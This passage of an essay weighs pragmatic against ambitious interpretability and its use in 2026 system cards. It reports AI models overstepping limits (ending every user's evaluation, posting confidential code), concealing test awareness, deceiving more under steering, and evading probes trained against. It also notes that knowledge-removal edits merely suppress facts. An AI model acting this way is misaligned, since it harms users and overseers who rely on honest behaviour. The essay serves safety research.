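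The result also gives Hendrycks and Hiscott some support, since steering works on a pattern spread over many neurons and doesn't require identifying a circuit. Their claim that the returns from interpretability were "roughly nonexistent" was a criticism of mechanistic interpretability.

Medicine is a good precedent for this approach, but a demanding one. Doctors can rely on drugs they only partly understand because researchers have tested them in controlled trials on thousands of patients, and because one human body works much like another. A steering vector that works on one model may do something else in another.

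Treating symptoms can also hide a problem. Nanda describes a well-known experiment in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit seemed to have replaced the old fact, because the model gave directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower. But in later tests, when people told an edited model that they loved the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, it answered "Rome". The edit had apparently left the old fact in place and added a much stronger one that overrode it. Nanda thinks most attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from models work the same way. This matters because it is much easier to disable whatever is suppressing a fact than to train the model on that fact again.

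### Whether useful work crowds out understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also from December 2025, Gao argues that researchers should still try to understand networks fully, even though most companies would rather have a fault fixed in two days than explained in two years. He compares pragmatic methods to fixing broken software by switching settings on and off until it works, which leaves people with no idea when the fault will come back. Future AI will probably be very different from today's, and the better researchers understand why a safety method works, the more likely it is to keep working, or at least to give some warning before it fails.

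Gao thinks researchers can measure progress in ambitious interpretability by replacing a model's activity with what their explanation predicts and seeing how much worse the model gets. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests he and his colleagues can think of, so the field uses weaker tests and has plenty of room to improve. He worries more about incentives than about measurement, because few people want to publish a more rigorous result that looks no more impressive than an earlier one. He admits full understanding might not be possible.

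In the main reply beneath the essay, a commenter asks what "full understanding" would be. The commenter thinks it is unattainable if it means that a person can answer any question about a model without handing the question to another system. The world is very detailed, and models absorb more of that detail than anyone can hold in their head. Having plenty of time to look things up wouldn't help enough, because to be sure of one answer, the person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. Gao could settle for answers that are much more reliable than pragmatic ones, but the commenter would then see little reason to call the work ambitious.

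This makes full understanding look like something to work toward without expecting to reach it. Biologists don't expect to finish understanding the cell, but they still learn more about it every year. The commenter likes most of the research that Gao recommends, partly because it is more likely to carry over to very different AI systems. But they dislike arguing for it by describing the benefits of something that is probably impossible.

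Another reader defends ambitious work by describing a problem that resembles antibiotic resistance, in which a drug kills susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. If a company uses a probe to find deceptive models and keeps adjusting its training until the probe stops reacting, it may end up with an honest model or with one whose deception the probe can't detect. The reader thinks a deeper explanation may be harder to evade and would let engineers correct the cause of the deception.

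Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), objects that researchers in pragmatic interpretability judge their work by two standards: whether they have learned something true about a model, and whether they have improved some number, such as the rate of deception. Working with a model's internals takes extra effort, but under the second standard it has to compete with simpler methods that don't require that effort. Yogesh expects the second standard to take over, so that only research that beats the simpler methods survives, and nobody asks separately whether it explained anything.

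Nanda's team partly answers this by saying that a proxy task can itself test understanding. Such tasks include finding a hidden goal in an auditing game and predicting the smallest change to a prompt that will alter a model's behaviour. The team used prompt changes to study a model that seemed to be resisting being switched off, and concluded that it was just confused. Some researchers have proposed a similar standard of smallest interventions for neural circuits. Sparse autoencoders are also a difficult case for Yogesh, because practical tasks exposed a weakness in them that the field's own score had hidden.

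The worry is more convincing when applied to slow work. Nanda's team recommends limiting open-ended exploration to a set period, ideally about two weeks, and then finding a task to check the result. The study of curve detectors took months, and the Alignment Research Center's attempts to explain a network with 432 weights have taken even longer and have no use at present. It is hard to think of a task Darwin could have used in 1838 to show within two weeks that natural selection was worth pursuing. The team claims only that an extra researcher will probably achieve more by working on practical problems, not that ambitious research should stop. That may well be true for each researcher who considers the question, but the field could still suffer if all of them follow the advice.

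### Interpretability in the system cards of 2026

In 2026 Anthropic began to treat interpretability as a routine part of its system cards, the reports that companies publish on the abilities and risks of each major model. The April card for Claude Mythos Preview has a separate section on what researchers found inside the model. According to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*, they trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. The autoencoder's features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

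They used these features to study incidents in which the model had behaved badly. In one, a user asked it to end one evaluation and it ended all users' evaluations. In another, it posted confidential code publicly. *Section 4a*, from the same set of summaries, reports that features for concealment, manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during these episodes, and concludes that the model was aware its actions were deceptive. Anthropic was "fairly confident" that the model was trying to complete its task by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal.

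Sparse autoencoders did prove useful, roughly as Nanda's team had recommended, for suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. But "aware" is a strong word for this evidence. A feature labeled "concealment" might become active because the model is hiding something, or because the situation is the kind in which people hide things. Korznikov and colleagues found that a label can fit a feature's activity well even when the autoencoder is poor. Suppressing the feature and checking whether the model then behaves more openly would give better evidence than the activity alone.

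The audit of Sonnet 4.5 has also become a standard procedure, and its results differ between models. For Claude Opus 4.6, using steering to weaken the model's awareness of tests only modestly increased some kinds of bad behaviour, mainly helping people with harmful requests. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than in tests. Alternatively, wondering whether a request is a test may be one of the ways the model recognises misuse, and it may do this with real users too. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz remarks in *Claude Opus 4.6* that it shouldn't be so hard to find out which is right. Steering also made the model talk less about being tested but had little effect on its unexpressed awareness, so it may have treated mainly the symptom. For Claude Opus 4.7, the same kind of intervention increased deceptive behaviour more than in any earlier model. Anthropic found this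 moderately concerning but released the model.

These differences support the view that each model needs its own examination, as each patient does. They also show how far the method is from Amodei's reliable scan, since a scan that two doctors can read in opposite ways doesn't settle the diagnosis. When Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from very low to low, citing increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Such incidents should have been less surprising if interpretability could already detect most of a model's problems.

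### Explanations made by machines, and for them

AI models now do much of this research. Agents wrote the descriptions of neurons that Tigges and colleagues tested. An agent also ran Sheshadri and colleagues' search for planted behaviours, but it often failed to use the evidence its tools produced. Agents have done better with natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026. These use one language model to translate another's activity into ordinary sentences. On an automated test of working out what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool outperformed those without it. During the audit of Opus 4.6, the tool also revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

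Such sentences are easy to read but may not be faithful. Yogesh quotes Anthropic's own warning that the translating model could draw conclusions that go beyond what the activity contains and describe structure that isn't there. Nobody can tell which part of the activity led to which part of the sentence. Researchers can check individual claims by other methods, as Anthropic did in its case studies, but this takes time and removes some of the advantage of automation.

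Another problem arises when the investigating model is related to the model it studies. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that the models used to evaluate Opus 4.8 came largely from the same family, so their agreement may reflect assumptions they share. Biologists don't have this problem, because their instruments are not related to the animals they study. Companies could reduce it by using models from other developers as investigators, though most large language models learn from much the same text.

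Even if AI succeeds in explaining a large model, people may not be able to follow the explanation. Suppose a full account of a model with a trillion weights needed only one bit for every thousand weights. At about ten bits per word, it would still be 100 million words long. Reading it would take more than two years of full-time work, and the company would have replaced the model several times by then.

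Whether an explanation like this counts as understanding depends on what people want from it. Mathematicians accept that four colours are enough for any map, although the 1976 proof relied on a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases, because the theorem is exact and they can check the program. The Alignment Research Center hopes for explanations that would let an algorithm calculate the chance of a precisely defined catastrophe, and people could trust those for similar reasons. They could not trust a machine's assurance that a model is honest in the same way, because nobody has defined honesty precisely enough for a program to verify it. Neither kind of explanation would satisfy the commenter who replied to Gao, or Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who want to know what people can understand.

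People can still learn some of what a machine has discovered. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, plays far better than any human. Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues found positions that it could solve and grandmasters couldn't, then used them to teach several grandmasters, including former world champions, a concept the program had developed itself. The grandmasters learned it and felt they had gained something new. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that this was the only example he knew of, and that he thought chess was easier than most subjects. But it suggests a practical test for AI systems that explain other models. An AI could teach its explanation to a group of people, who would then predict, without the AI's help, what the explained model will do after researchers change something inside it.
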